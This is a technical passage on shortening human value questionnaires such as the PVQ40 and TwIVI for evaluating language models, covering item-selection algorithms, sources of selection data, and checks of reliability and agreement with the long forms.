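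Yarkoni warns that a form made this way inherits every problem of the original, because the algorithm has no theory of what the items should measure. It also ignores anything missing from the cost. His $R^2$, like any correlation, misses a shift that raises every model's power score equally. Yarkoni had little reason to worry about such shifts, because most personality research is about how scores vary with other variables. An evaluator who wants to preserve value profiles could replace the sum in the cost with

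$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{MV}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(s_{mv}-l_{mv}\right)^2$$

where $s_{mv}$ and $l_{mv}$ are the centred short and long scores of model $m$ on value $v$, for $M$ models and $V$ values. Take ten values with equal numbers of items and a short form that is perfect except that it adds two points to every model's power score. Centring turns the error into +1.8 for power and −0.2 for each other value, which gives a loss of .36. The item cost $I$ needs a new setting when the loss changes, because the two are now in different units.

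### Ant colony optimisation and simulated annealing

Ant colony optimisation imitates how ants find a short route to food. Ants leave a chemical trail as they walk. More ants pass along the shortest route in a given time, so its trail becomes stronger and attracts more ants. To shorten a questionnaire, the computer draws several random sets of items and scores each set. It then makes the items in the best sets more likely to be drawn and repeats the process until the same items keep coming up.

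Schroeders and colleagues scored each set of items on four criteria: how well a one-factor model fitted, reliability, average difficulty, and how far correlations with outside variables differed from those of the full test. They converted the criteria to comparable scales and added them with equal weight, but this doesn't make them equally influential. By their formulas, a drop in reliability from .90 to .80 lowers the total by .23, while an increase from .03 to .05 in the largest change in correlation lowers it by .38. Anyone who adapts such a function to value questionnaires should work out a few such trade-offs before running the search.

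This elaborate scoring brought no clear benefit over Yarkoni's simple cost function. With 15 items, reliability was .90 for the ant colony form and .86 for the genetic algorithm's, and Schroeders and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two methods across their criteria. The genetic algorithm took ten minutes and the ant colony more than 24 hours. Schroeders and colleagues suggest the results were similar because a form that correlates almost perfectly with the full test tends to preserve its other properties too. They tested the forms on the same 14,500 pupils whose answers they used to select the items, but with so many pupils, chance should have contributed little to the results.

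Simulated annealing works on one set at a time. The computer starts with a random set that meets the content requirements, swaps one item for another, and compares the losses. It keeps the new set if the loss is lower. If the loss is higher by $\Delta$, it still keeps the new set with probability

$$p=e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ is a tolerance that starts high and gradually falls towards zero. With $T=.10$, the computer accepts a change that raises the loss by .05 about 61% of the time. With $T=.01$ it accepts the same change less than 1% of the time. Accepting some worse sets early on matters because two items may be good only in combination. If swapping in either one alone makes the set worse, a search that accepts only improvements will never find the pair.

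*A Comparison of Automated Scale Short Form Selection Strategies* (2019) compared simulated annealing and ant colony optimisation with a genetic algorithm and tabu search, which makes small changes to the current set of items while avoiding sets it has already visited. On questionnaires with one or three factors, simulated annealing gave the best model fit and ant colony optimisation the highest reliability. On questionnaires whose items reflected both a general factor and narrower ones, simulated annealing again fitted best, but tabu search was the most reliable. The paper recommends simulated annealing because its fit was consistently the best and its reliability only slightly lower. This suits an evaluator who cares most about factor structure, but one who mainly wants to rank AI models might reasonably prefer a slightly more reliable method.

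None of these methods guarantees the best possible form, and each can select different items when it starts from different random numbers. Schroeders and colleagues ran the ant colony algorithm three times and kept the best result. If several runs select different sets of items with almost the same loss, experts can choose between the sets by content.

### The short forms of the Portrait Values Questionnaire

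Sandy, Gosling and Koelkebeck (2014) directly compared search and judgement on a value questionnaire for human respondents. They shortened the PVQ40 to 20 and to 10 items, once with a genetic algorithm and once with the conventional approach, in which researchers select items themselves using psychometric analyses. Their paper, *Psychometric Comparison of Automated Versus Rational Methods of Scale Abbreviation*, describes the psychometric qualities of the resulting forms as "strikingly similar". The algorithm's main advantage was speed, as it took minutes to run.

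A likely reason for the similarity is that there were few items to choose from. The PVQ40 averages four items per value, and there are only six ways to choose two of four. Researchers who know the items well could probably find a good pair without a computer. A longer questionnaire leaves more room for improvement. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Abbreviate the Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised (PPI-R)* (Eisenbarth, Lilienfeld and Yarkoni, 2014) used the answers of three large samples of German students to produce a 40-item form, which outperformed a conventionally built one. Value questionnaires with two to six items per construct resemble the PVQ40 more closely, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a computer search to make up for a weak long form.

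Sandy, Gosling and colleagues (2017) later developed the 20- and ten-item inventories now in use, the TwIVI and TIVI, in *The Development and Validation of Brief and Ultrabrief Measures of Values*. They chose the items using the answers of 38,049 people and evaluated them on a separate sample of 29,143. They report that both inventories captured the pattern and size of the PVQ40's correlations. The separate sample rules out the possibility that the items merely suited the people whose answers were used to choose them. With nearly 30,000 people, random error in a correlation is only about .006, so even small losses would have been visible.

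Gosling, in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, lists two items per value for the TwIVI and one for the TIVI, each on the usual six-point scale, and allows anyone to use them for any purpose. One of the items is "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures." Users can either centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean over all items, or include that mean as a control variable in their analysis. Centring makes the scores depend on each other more in a shorter form. In the TIVI, raising the power answer by one point lowers the centred score of each of the other nine values by 0.1. In the TwIVI, raising one answer by a point lowers them by 0.05. With one item per value, an evaluator also cannot calculate alpha, and a refusal leaves that value without a score.

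Giving every value the same number of items simplifies scoring but covers the broader values less fully. Two items can't represent all three topics of universalism unless one of them covers more than one topic, and a single item will usually leave out two. *Operationalizing the theory of human values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) treats this as a general problem for measures of Schwartz's values, because the items must be similar enough to form a scale but varied enough to cover the whole theory. An evaluator interested in universalism could add an item to the TwIVI for the missing topic, but would then need to validate the new form.

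The questionnaire's designers can also shorten the items themselves. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) revised the European Social Survey's 21 items into 20 shorter, simpler ones in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. This saves people reading time, but it would hardly reduce the number of calls to a model. Because the wording changed, the result is also a revision rather than a short form, so evidence about the old items applies to it only indirectly.

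### From 13 items to six

Hegemann and colleagues used expert ratings and factor analysis to narrow their items to 13, then applied Yarkoni's algorithm to make a shorter form for quick use. They ran it separately on the eight understanding items and the five manifestation items, with the item cost of .05 from Yarkoni's first two studies, and it kept three of each. The short scores correlate with the full scores at .951 for understanding and .975 for manifestation, and the alphas are .79 and .84.

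These figures are close to what an average choice of items would give. For manifestation, whose five-item scale has an alpha of .905, three average items would correlate about .97 with the full scale and have an alpha of .85. For understanding, an average choice gives a correlation of about .92 and an alpha of .75, so the search helped somewhat there. But the search wasn't necessary, because five items have 31 possible subsets and eight have 255, and a computer could have checked them all in an instant.

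The number of items also depended heavily on the borrowed item cost. For manifestation, three items reached an $R^2$ of .941. A fourth item would have been worth keeping only if it raised this above .991 with a cost of .05, or above .951 with a cost of .01. If an evaluator takes the item cost from another study, that value will largely determine the length of the form.

Hegemann and colleagues selected the six items using answers from 777 people, the 518 from the factor analysis and 259 from the second sample. They then used people from the second sample to test the short form's consistency and its correlations with trust in automation and with a scale of how creepy a technology seems. These tests show that the six items still behave like the 13 among people whose answers helped to choose them. Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and call for independent studies of the short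 form on its own.

The test of group differences is more independent, because at most 259 of the 658 people analysed had taken part in selection. Each participant saw either a good or a bad version of an AI system. The system was either a car that turned left carefully or riskily, or a travel agent that planned a trip to London in England or mistakenly to London, Ontario. The table gives the difference between the good and bad versions in standard deviations ($d$).

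| Comparison | Subscale | 13 items | 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Manifestation | .806 | .818 |
| Car | Understanding | .238 | .200 |
| Travel agent | Manifestation | .956 | .967 |
| Travel agent | Understanding | .453 | .417 |

Three of the four differences remained clearly significant, but the $p$-value for the difference in understanding between the two cars rose from .035 to .076. The short form may still be able to detect this difference, because the estimate fell only from .238 to .200 and the 95% interval around the original estimate already ran from .02 to .46. The drop in alpha from .89 to .79 should by itself reduce the difference to about .22. Even a small reduction matters for an effect this weak. Detecting a difference of .200 as dependably as one of .238 takes about 40% more respondents, which offsets much of the saving from asking fewer questions.

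## Whose answers to select from: people, models, simulated people or the text alone

The 20 items of the TwIVI were chosen using answers from 38,049 people. A sample of language models cannot be that large, so an evaluator who wants a short form for models has to select items using answers from a few dozen models or use a substitute. The possible substitutes are answers from people, answers from simulated people (one model playing many characters) and the wording of the items. Each of these four options depends on a different assumption.

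| Source | What the evaluator has to assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | Items that separate people also separate models | Paying respondents, unless the data already exist |
| Models | The models tested resemble the ones to be evaluated later | Giving every model the whole long form |
| Simulated people | Characters played by one model differ in the way that people, or other models, differ | Many calls to one model |
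| Item text | Items with similar wording get similar answers | Almost nothing |

### People

People differ widely in their values, and large data sets already exist for the established questionnaires. Models may differ much less. Suppose an item correlates .50 with benevolence among people. If models vary half as much as people in benevolence and the error in the item stays the same, the correlation among models is only about .28. An item can also separate models for reasons unrelated to values. A model might rate "It is important to her to have a good time" low because its developers trained it to deny having experiences. It would then score low on hedonism whatever advice it gives about leisure.

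Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to select the items in *Value Portrait*, then used those items to compare 44 models. Each item pairs a question that someone might ask a chatbot with one possible reply. They started with about 1.1 million questions from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. Automatic filters and a manual review left 104 questions, 26 from each source. GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each question, which made 520 pairs.

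The raters were 681 people from the recruitment site Prolific. For each pair, an average of 46 raters used the PVQ's six-point scale to rate how similar the reply was to their own thoughts. They also completed the PVQ21 and a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. Han and colleagues correlated the ratings of each pair with the raters' scores on the ten values and five traits, and kept correlations stronger than .30 in either direction with a p-value below .05. This left 836 of the 7,800 correlations, 549 of them with values. The raters earned £9 an hour for an expected 20 minutes, so the whole data set cost roughly £2,000 plus fees.

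### How many of these pairs passed by chance

If the pairs had nothing to do with values or personality, a correlation calculated from 46 raters would still be stronger than .30 about 4.3% of the time. The expected number of chance passes is therefore

$$7{,}800 \times 0.0428 \approx 334$$

or 40% of the 836. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because some of the 7,800 correlations are real and can't be false alarms. Han and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, would divide .05 by 7,800 and require a correlation of about .60, which few if any pairs are likely to reach. Testing the selected pairs on new raters would be more useful. With another 46 raters per pair, only about seven of 334 chance correlations would pass again in the same direction.

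A second sample would need more than 46 raters to avoid losing good items. Han and colleagues chose that number to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, but doing so takes about 85. With 46 raters, a pair whose true correlation is .30 passes about half the time, and one whose true correlation is .20 passes about a quarter of the time.

Many pairs correlate with several values. When a pair correlates with two values in the same direction, those values are on average 1.59 steps apart on Schwartz's circle, compared with 3.54 steps when the directions differ. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the items are valid. But random ratings would produce a similar pattern. People who score high on benevolence, for example, also tend to score high on universalism, so ratings that happen to correlate with one will tend to correlate with the other.

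In one pair, the question asks what to do about feeling lonely, and the reply suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Agreement with this reply correlates .49 with achievement, .37 with power and −.34 with benevolence, so a model that endorses the advice gains points for achievement and power. Chance could easily explain the .49 correlation, since four or five of 7,800 correlations between unrelated variables would be at least that strong. An expert who checked the content would probably have rejected the pair as a measure of achievement.

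There is some evidence that the items work on models as a group. Across models, alpha ranges from .76 for tradition to .96 for power. These figures are limited evidence, because a scale with 30 items reaches .90 with an average correlation between items of only .23, and a shared tendency to give high ratings could account for much of that correlation.

A better test is to instruct a model to hold a particular value and check whether its score for that value rises. Han and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for each of ten values. The score for the intended value rose every time, but it rose more than all the others for only four values: universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction. When they told the model to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only .11, but its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Alternatively, the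 benevolence score may have had little room to rise because it was already high, or the pairs that measure benevolence in people may not measure it in GPT-4o. An evaluator can run the same test on the items of any long form with a few hundred calls, and should be suspicious of items whose answers don't change when the model is told to hold the value they are meant to measure.

### Models

Choosing items based on models' own answers avoids assuming that models resemble people, but there are few models to use as respondents, and many score at the same end of the scale. Han and colleagues report centred scores for 27 of their models. Benevolence is above the model's own average in 25 of them, and power in only one. To rank such models on power, an evaluator needs items that distinguish between low levels of concern for it.

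The models are also related. The 44 in *Value Portrait* come from eight developers, and 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen or models that DeepSeek built on it. If each developer had contributed equally and models from the same developer correlated .50 in their answers to an item, the 44 models would estimate the item's average rating about as precisely as 13 or 14 unrelated models. Models from the same developer can still differ greatly. The September 2024 version of Mistral Small scored −.22 on benevolence, and the January 2025 version scored .92. It is therefore better to measure how similar related models' answers are than to assume it.

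Selecting by factor loadings also assumes that the human factors exist in models' answers. The evidence from *Value Portrait* is mixed. Telling GPT-4o to value power raised its achievement score by .49 and lowered its universalism score by 1.10, as Schwartz's circle predicts. But telling it to value universalism raised the neighbouring value of benevolence by only .05, while raising security by .59. These results come from one model under different instructions, so they can't show whether different models vary along the same ten dimensions. In a 2024 study of simulated respondents, Petrov and colleagues found that models with simple persona descriptions failed to meet psychometric criteria. An evaluator who has only models' answers should therefore keep Schwartz's assignment of items to values fixed and use the answers only to choose between items for the same value.

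Researchers have used models' answers to select questions more often for ability tests than for value questionnaires. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) used the results of 591 models to shorten three tests to about 60 questions each: HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The short forms' reliability, estimated with a coefficient similar to alpha, is .96 for Winogrande and .99 for the other two, and their scores correlate about .90 with scores on the full tests.

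A correlation of .90 leaves 19% of the variance unshared. Unreliability explains little of that, because a form with a reliability of .96 could correlate up to .98 with a perfectly reliable full test. The selected questions may therefore measure something slightly different from the full test, which would change the ranking of some models. Or they may be easier or harder than the rest, which would make the relationship between short and full scores nonlinear.

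These results are encouraging for the method but give little evidence that it works for value questionnaires. Ability tests have right answers, and models vary widely in how many they get. The study also had an outside check on the short forms, each model's number of parameters, which predicted the short scores slightly better than the full ones. Nobody knows whether to expect larger models to be more benevolent, so evaluators of values have no such simple check.

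Safety benchmarks are closer to value questionnaires, because they test how a model chooses to respond and many models score near the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six of them, with 100 to 11,435 items and answers from 29 to 82 models. It used the two-parameter model described earlier, with a safe response in place of agreement. One of its methods builds a fixed subset by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the standard errors of the models' estimated levels. A variant takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty, so the subset doesn't concentrate on one part of the scale.

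They report that fixed subsets reproduced the full rankings with 80% to 99.8% fewer items. They tested each selection on ten models that had been held out from it, which is much stronger evidence than agreement on the models used for selection. But reductions this large won't carry over to a value questionnaire, because each benchmark yields a single score from hundreds or thousands of partly redundant items. Cutting the PVQ40 by 80% would leave eight items to measure ten values.

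Item response theory can also separate models that cluster at the top, but the levels it gives them may be unreliable. On a set of 1,000 human-written attacks collected by Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, and the method still spread those 67 over levels from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models nearly five units apart had safety rates of .957 and .999, a difference of 42 responses, and the safer one gave only one unsafe response. A benchmark without extremely difficult items gives almost no information at a level of 6, so one or two different responses could move such a model a long way. Any ranking of near-perfect models by these levels needs a repeat test to check that the order holds.

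The number of models also matters. For two of the benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and held out ten, which left 19 safe-or-unsafe responses per item for estimating two parameters. A value item with six answer options has six parameters to estimate. Spagliardi and colleagues also discard items that all or nearly all the models answer the same way, so their method doesn't suit a developer who compares checkpoints.

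### Simulated people

A model can answer as hundreds of characters, which solves the shortage of respondents if the characters differ as real people do. Characters given only demographic details don't seem to. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers as various characters with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. As a man, GPT-4o scored .58 higher on tradition than as a woman, while in the survey women scored .11 higher than men. As a left-wing character, it scored .74 higher on hedonism than as a right-wing one, compared with .03 in the survey. The model and the people answered different questionnaires, so the sizes of these differences aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain why the gender difference on tradition is reversed. An evaluator who selected items using such characters would tend to keep those that elicit the model's stereotypes.

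Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, also gave virtual respondents mediators, their term for circumstances that change how a trait shows up in an answer. For example, an extraverted person who already has many friends may not care for social events, so an item about enjoying them can underestimate that person's extraversion. A good item should still measure the trait across many such circumstances.

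Lim and colleagues had models write 160 new items for the ten Schwartz values, four times as many as in the PVQ40. They created 500 simulated respondents for each value. Each respondent's prompt included a statement that the person valued it highly and a short personal description with one mediator inserted. GPT-4.1-mini answered the new items and the PVQ40 items as each respondent, with the answer options in both orders. Lim and colleagues kept the four new items per value that correlated best with the simulated PVQ40 score.

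To check the choice, they gave the same items to 76 real people. The table shows the average correlation, across the ten values, between the chosen items and those people's PVQ40 scores.

| How the items were chosen | Average correlation among people |
|---|---|
| At random | .258 |
| Simulated people with demographic details | .304 |
| A model rating the items from their wording | .332 |
| Simulated people without mediators | .333 |
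| Simulated people with the best type of mediator | .347 |
| The best possible choice, using the real answers | .432 |

The simulation did better than about 87% of all possible selections. For values, though, it barely improved on asking a model to rate the items, and it takes 200,000 calls where rating takes a few thousand at most. The gap was larger on Big Five items, .632 for the simulation against .599 for the ratings. The PVQ40's own items averaged .605, far above any selection of new ones, but this is inflated because each item is part of the score it correlates with.

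The saving in money is also small. At the prices assumed earlier, 200,000 calls cost about $60, while paying 76 people £9 an hour for a half-hour survey would cost around £340. An evaluator who can recruit people has little reason to accept a substitute that predicts their answers only moderately well.

Simulated data may be more useful for studying which items belong together. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with about 300 people each. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini impersonate British people of a given age, gender and ethnicity. Two studies compared simulated and real answers to existing questionnaires. In the other two, the researchers built new questionnaires from simulated answers before giving them to people, so the model couldn't have seen the human data during training.

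The intended factors appeared in three of the four studies, and items loaded on them to a similar degree in the simulated and real data, but the distributions and variances of the scores differed markedly. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that simulated data can support early work on a questionnaire's structure but can't replace validation on individuals. An evaluator might therefore use simulated answers to spot an item that loads on the wrong factor, but not to find items that are hard enough to agree with, since item information depends on how the answers are distributed.

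Their procedure may also have made the items look more coherent than they are. The model answered the whole questionnaire in a single list, so each answer could influence the ones after it. The researchers also averaged the answers to three differently worded prompts, which would reduce random variation.

Both teams checked their simulations against people, which is the right test for a questionnaire meant for people but doesn't show that the selected items will distinguish one company's assistant from another's. Simulated people are a natural source of selection data for evaluating how a model plays characters, because the characters are then the respondents being evaluated.

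### The wording alone

A computer can compare the meanings of items without any answers. A language model converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to shorten questionnaires.

1. Rewrite negatively worded items as positive ones and convert all items into embeddings.
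2. Reduce each embedding to about 5 to 15 numbers.
3. Group items that lie close together, and leave out any that fit no group.
4. List the typical words of each group and merge groups whose words are nearly the same.
5. Keep the items that belong most clearly to each group.

On questionnaires about negative emotions, personality and well-being, the method removed 60.5% of the items on average. Wang and colleagues report that the remaining items kept acceptable psychometric properties and preserved the pattern of correlations between factors. They present the method as a first step before testing on respondents. It suits long questionnaires better than short ones because their recommended settings require at least three to five items per group. With those settings, it could not recover the ten values in the PVQ21, which has only two items for most values.

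Similar wording is good evidence that two items are redundant. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Ravenda and colleagues in which the similarity between items' meanings strongly predicted the correlation between people's answers. Comparing the text of items therefore helps to avoid keeping two universalism items about nature and none about justice, but it can't show whether respondents agree with an item or how much they differ on it. Similarity can also mislead when items share a topic but express opposite values. "It is important to her to obey her parents" and "It is important to her to question her parents" have nearly identical wording, yet a respondent who strongly endorses one will usually reject the other. This is presumably a particular problem for Schwartz's values, since his theory is largely about such conflicts.

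Even careful readers may misjudge what an item measures. Han and colleagues took 20 items from each of two data sets in which human annotators or models had labelled texts with values, and asked about 40 people to respond to each item. Responses correlated with the labelled value for only one of the 20 ValueNet items and two of the 20 FULCRA items. Of 80 replies that GPT-4o wrote to express particular values, only nine correlated with the intended value. With 40 respondents, an item whose true correlation is .30 would fail this test more than half the time, so the labels are probably better than these figures suggest. Most PVQ items also name their value more directly than, say, a reply about loneliness does.

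Wording might predict models' answers better than people's, because a model has only the text to go on. An evaluator who has already given a long form to 25 models can check this without collecting more answers, by comparing how similar each pair of items is in wording with how strongly the models' ratings of them correlate. If only items that share a phrase correlate strongly, the models may be responding to the phrase rather than to the value.

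### Using several sources together

The sources fail in different ways, so an evaluator can use one to limit the errors introduced by another. Suppose a questionnaire measures ten values with four items each, and the short form will keep two items per value. Each value has six possible pairs of items, which gives $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible forms. If the evaluator chooses among them using only the answers of 25 models, the choice may depend heavily on chance.

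Researchers can first use expert judgement and existing human data to rule out pairs that cover only one topic or have performed poorly with people. If three pairs per value remain, the number of possible forms falls to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, all of them defensible before any model has answered. The models' answers are then needed only to choose the form that separates models best.

Sometimes the sources will disagree about an item, for example when it separates people well but every model gives it the top rating. Such an item is still worth keeping if the evaluator wants to compare models with human data.

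## Checking the short form against the long form

An evaluator can check four things with the questionnaire alone: whether the short form gives the same scores as the long form, whether it preserves each model's value profile, whether its scores are reliable, and whether its items still group into the intended values. These checks are easy to confuse because most of them produce a correlation or an alpha. The meaning of that figure depends on what varied in the data used to calculate it.

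| Check | Typical figure | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of scores | Correlation between short and long scores for one value | Models |
| Agreement of profiles | Rank correlation between short and long profiles of one model | Values |
| Reliability | Alpha | Models or personas |
| Repeatability | Spread of a score over repeated runs | Runs of one model |
| Structure across models | Correlations between values, factor loadings | Models or personas |
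| Structure within a model | Share of the variance between items that the values explain | Items |

Suppose 25 models all rate every benevolence item 6, every power item 1 and every security item 4. Each model's answers are consistent within a value, and any short form reproduces its profile perfectly. But alpha and the correlation between short and long scores are undefined, because the scores don't vary across models.

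### Agreement of scores

For each value, the evaluator compares the models' scores on the short and long forms. The evaluator should report the average and largest differences along with the correlation, because the correlation doesn't change if every model scores higher or lower on the short form by the same amount.

The correlation also has a more basic fault, which is that the short form's items are part of the long form. Take $k$ items that have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation with one another, and keep $m$ of them. Each kept item covaries with only one item in the long form, itself, so the covariance between the two sums is $m\sigma^2$. The short sum has variance $m\sigma^2$ and the long sum $k\sigma^2$, which gives

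$$r=\frac{m\sigma^2}{\sqrt{m\sigma^2\cdot k\sigma^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

Three of six items therefore correlate .71 with the total even though the six measure nothing in common. If the items have an average correlation $\bar r$ with one another, the same steps give

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{m\,(1+(k-1)\bar r)}{k\,(1+(m-1)\bar r)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{\text{short}}}{\alpha_{\text{long}}}}$$

The table shows what an average choice of items would achieve.

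| Items kept | $\bar r=0$ | $\bar r=.25$ | $\bar r=.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | .50 | .66 | .79 |
| 2 of 4 | .71 | .84 | .91 |
| 2 of 6 | .58 | .77 | .88 |
| 3 of 6 | .71 | .87 | .94 |

*Part-Whole Correlations and Test Reliability* (Tucker, 1951) gives a table of the part-whole correlations expected for tests of different reliabilities. An evaluator can use these as a baseline. The PVQ40's alpha implies an average correlation of .31 between items. At that level, two average items correlate .86 with the four-item scale they come from, so a correlation of .86 is not evidence that a short form's items were well chosen.

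One remedy is to subtract the error that the two scores share. With both scores as sums, the corrected correlation is

$$r_c=r-(1-\rho_{\text{short}})\,\frac{s_{\text{short}}}{s_{\text{long}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{short}}$ is the short form's reliability and the $s$ terms are standard deviations across models. For the uncorrelated items, the reliability is zero and the correction takes .71 down to zero, as it should. For three of six items with an average correlation of .25, it takes .87 down to .58.

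The result depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. Alpha counts everything specific to an item as error, including reactions that would recur every time, so a correction that uses alpha removes those reactions too. Psychologists have also overcorrected in other ways. According to *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error when assessing the validity* (2008), investigators misapplied a correction Levy published in 1967 and got correlations that were too low. The paper explains that the correction should use data about the selected subtests, not the full scale. In *A new method for estimating the variance overlap*, Pfeiffer, Hagemann and Backenstraß (2011) respond to guidelines by Smith and his co-authors by proposing another estimate of the variance the two forms share.

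All these corrections assume that errors on different items are independent. Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis show that the Spearman-Brown formula, the correction for unreliability and the limit that reliability places on validity can all fail when the errors of two tests correlate. A model that tends to answer 5 regardless of the item makes correlated errors.

Correlating the score on the kept items with the score on the dropped ones is a cruder check that avoids the overlap. This correlation is zero for the uncorrelated items and .50 for six items with an average correlation of .25, split into three and three. If it is lower than expected, the dropped items may be the bad ones, so the evaluator has to read them before concluding that the short form is poor.

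### Giving the two forms separately

Another remedy is to give the two forms separately, as *On the sins of short-form development* recommends. This works with people because chance errors differ between sittings. Misreading an item or being in a bad mood at one sitting affects only the score from that sitting.

An answer combines the respondent's level on the value, a stable reaction to the particular item, and momentary noise. Only the noise changes in a second sitting. Suppose again that the short form keeps three of six items with an average correlation of .25, and that noise makes up half of the variance the items don't share. The short form then correlates .87 with the long form from the same sitting, but .72 with the long form from a different sitting.

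A model at temperature zero answers with hardly any random noise, so its second set of answers is nearly the same as its first, and the correlation stays close to .87. If the evaluator also asks one item per call, leaving out the other items can't affect the model's answers, so a separate run of the short form costs money and adds almost no information.

The second run has to differ in a way that can change the model's answers. The evaluator can paraphrase the items or reverse the answer options, so that the model's reaction to a particular wording can vary between runs. When the whole questionnaire goes into one prompt, a separate run of the short form is useful even without paraphrases, because the dropped items no longer influence the answers to the remaining ones.

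A stricter design gives the two forms to different respondents. In *Validation of Short-Form Scales of Self-Control, Procedural Justice, and Moral Foundations*, Roche, Lee and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,191 American adults to either the existing long scales or short ones they had written. They found that the short scales did as well as the long ones, and sometimes better, on factor structure, reliability and validity.

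Each group answered only one version, so shared answers can't have inflated the short scales' results. A short moral foundations scale outperforming the long one is also less surprising than it sounds, because Sibley and colleagues found reliabilities of .48 to .67 for the original scales. They didn't test short versions. But comparing groups can't show whether one person would get the same score on both forms, which an evaluator needs to know to rank individual models. Each model can take both forms, so the evaluator can check this directly.

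### Agreement of value profiles

To compare profiles, the evaluator ranks each model's values by the short scores and again by the long scores, then correlates the two rankings. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest example for value questionnaires in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open-weight models the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, along with the BFI-44, a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and its ten-item short form, the BFI-10. They ran each model at temperature zero, presented the answer options in both orders, and averaged the two answers.

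| Model | PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | BFI-44 with BFI-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .81 | .90 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .42 | .67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .46 | .92 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .67 | .21 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .85 | .89 |
| Mean | .74 | .77 |

An evaluator who used the PVQ-21 to describe GPT-OSS 20B would get a ranking of values that only loosely resembles the PVQ-40 ranking, even though the means look respectable. Evaluators should therefore always report the range with the mean.

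Some of the low figures come from near-ties. Qwen 2.5 7B scores seven of the ten values between 1.00 and 1.50 on the PVQ-40's six-point scale, so changing one answer can move a value several places in the ranking. On the BFI-44, Qwen 3 235B scores four of the five traits between 4.39 and 4.80. Here the short form may reproduce the scores quite well but still change their order. Evaluators can avoid this by counting only pairs of values that differ by more than, say, half a point on the long form.

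High agreement between forms can also mislead, because models resemble one another. The PVQ-40 scores that Song and colleagues publish give an average agreement of .59 between the profiles of different models, over all 28 pairs. This is not far below the .74 between two forms answered by the same model. Qwen 3 235B's PVQ-40 profile agrees more closely with Qwen 2.5 72B's PVQ-40 profile (.96) than with its own PVQ-21 profile (.67).

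Much of the .74 may thus reflect a ranking of values that most of these models share, with benevolence and self-direction near the top and power near the bottom. A short form that gave every model this ranking would pass the check without measuring anything specific to each model. A better test is whether a model's short profile matches its own long profile more closely than it matches other models' long profiles. Subtracting the models' average profile before correlating serves the same purpose.

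### Reliability

The evaluator has to calculate the short form's reliability anew, from answers to the short form. Widaman and colleagues warn against assuming that the original figure still holds. They also prefer a different coefficient. Alpha assumes that all items reflect one factor equally strongly, which they say rarely if ever happens. Coefficient omega allows the items' loadings to differ:

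$$\omega=1-\frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{s_X^2}$$

Here $u_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ that no common factor explains, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total score.

Omega can include variance that comes from how items are worded. Widaman and colleagues calculate it for six self-esteem items, four worded positively and two negatively, answered by 6,753 people. With a single factor, alpha and omega are both about .84. Adding a second factor for the negatively worded items raises omega to .88. The extra .04 counts as reliable because those two items vary together, but they may do so because of their wording. An evaluator of models would usually want to exclude that part.

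A reliability coefficient becomes easier to use once it is converted into points on the scale. The standard error of measurement is

$$s_E=s_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the models' benevolence scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reliability of .70, each score has a standard error of 0.27. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 0.39, so their scores must differ by about 0.76 points before the evaluator can be reasonably sure which model scores higher. If most of the models score within one point of each other, this short form can separate the highest-scoring models from the lowest, but it can't reliably rank most of the others.

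Repeatability is separate from alpha and concerns how consistent one model's score is over many runs. The evaluator can measure it even for a form with one item per value, where alpha doesn't exist. A score that is the same in every run may still rest on two items that disagree with the rest of the scale. A form can also have a high alpha across 25 models while one model's score varies widely from run to run.

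An alpha calculated over repeated runs of a single model, with all the items in one prompt, shows whether a run that happens to start with high ratings continues with them. This may help show how earlier answers influence later ones, but it doesn't show whether the form can distinguish between models.

### Structure

Researchers usually test a short form's structure by checking whether the items for each value still form one factor and whether neighbouring values still correlate more strongly than opposite ones. Widaman and colleagues recommend fitting the same statistical model twice, once with all the items and once with the subset, with the same outside variables in both. The subset passes if the construct's mean, variance and correlations with those variables hardly change.

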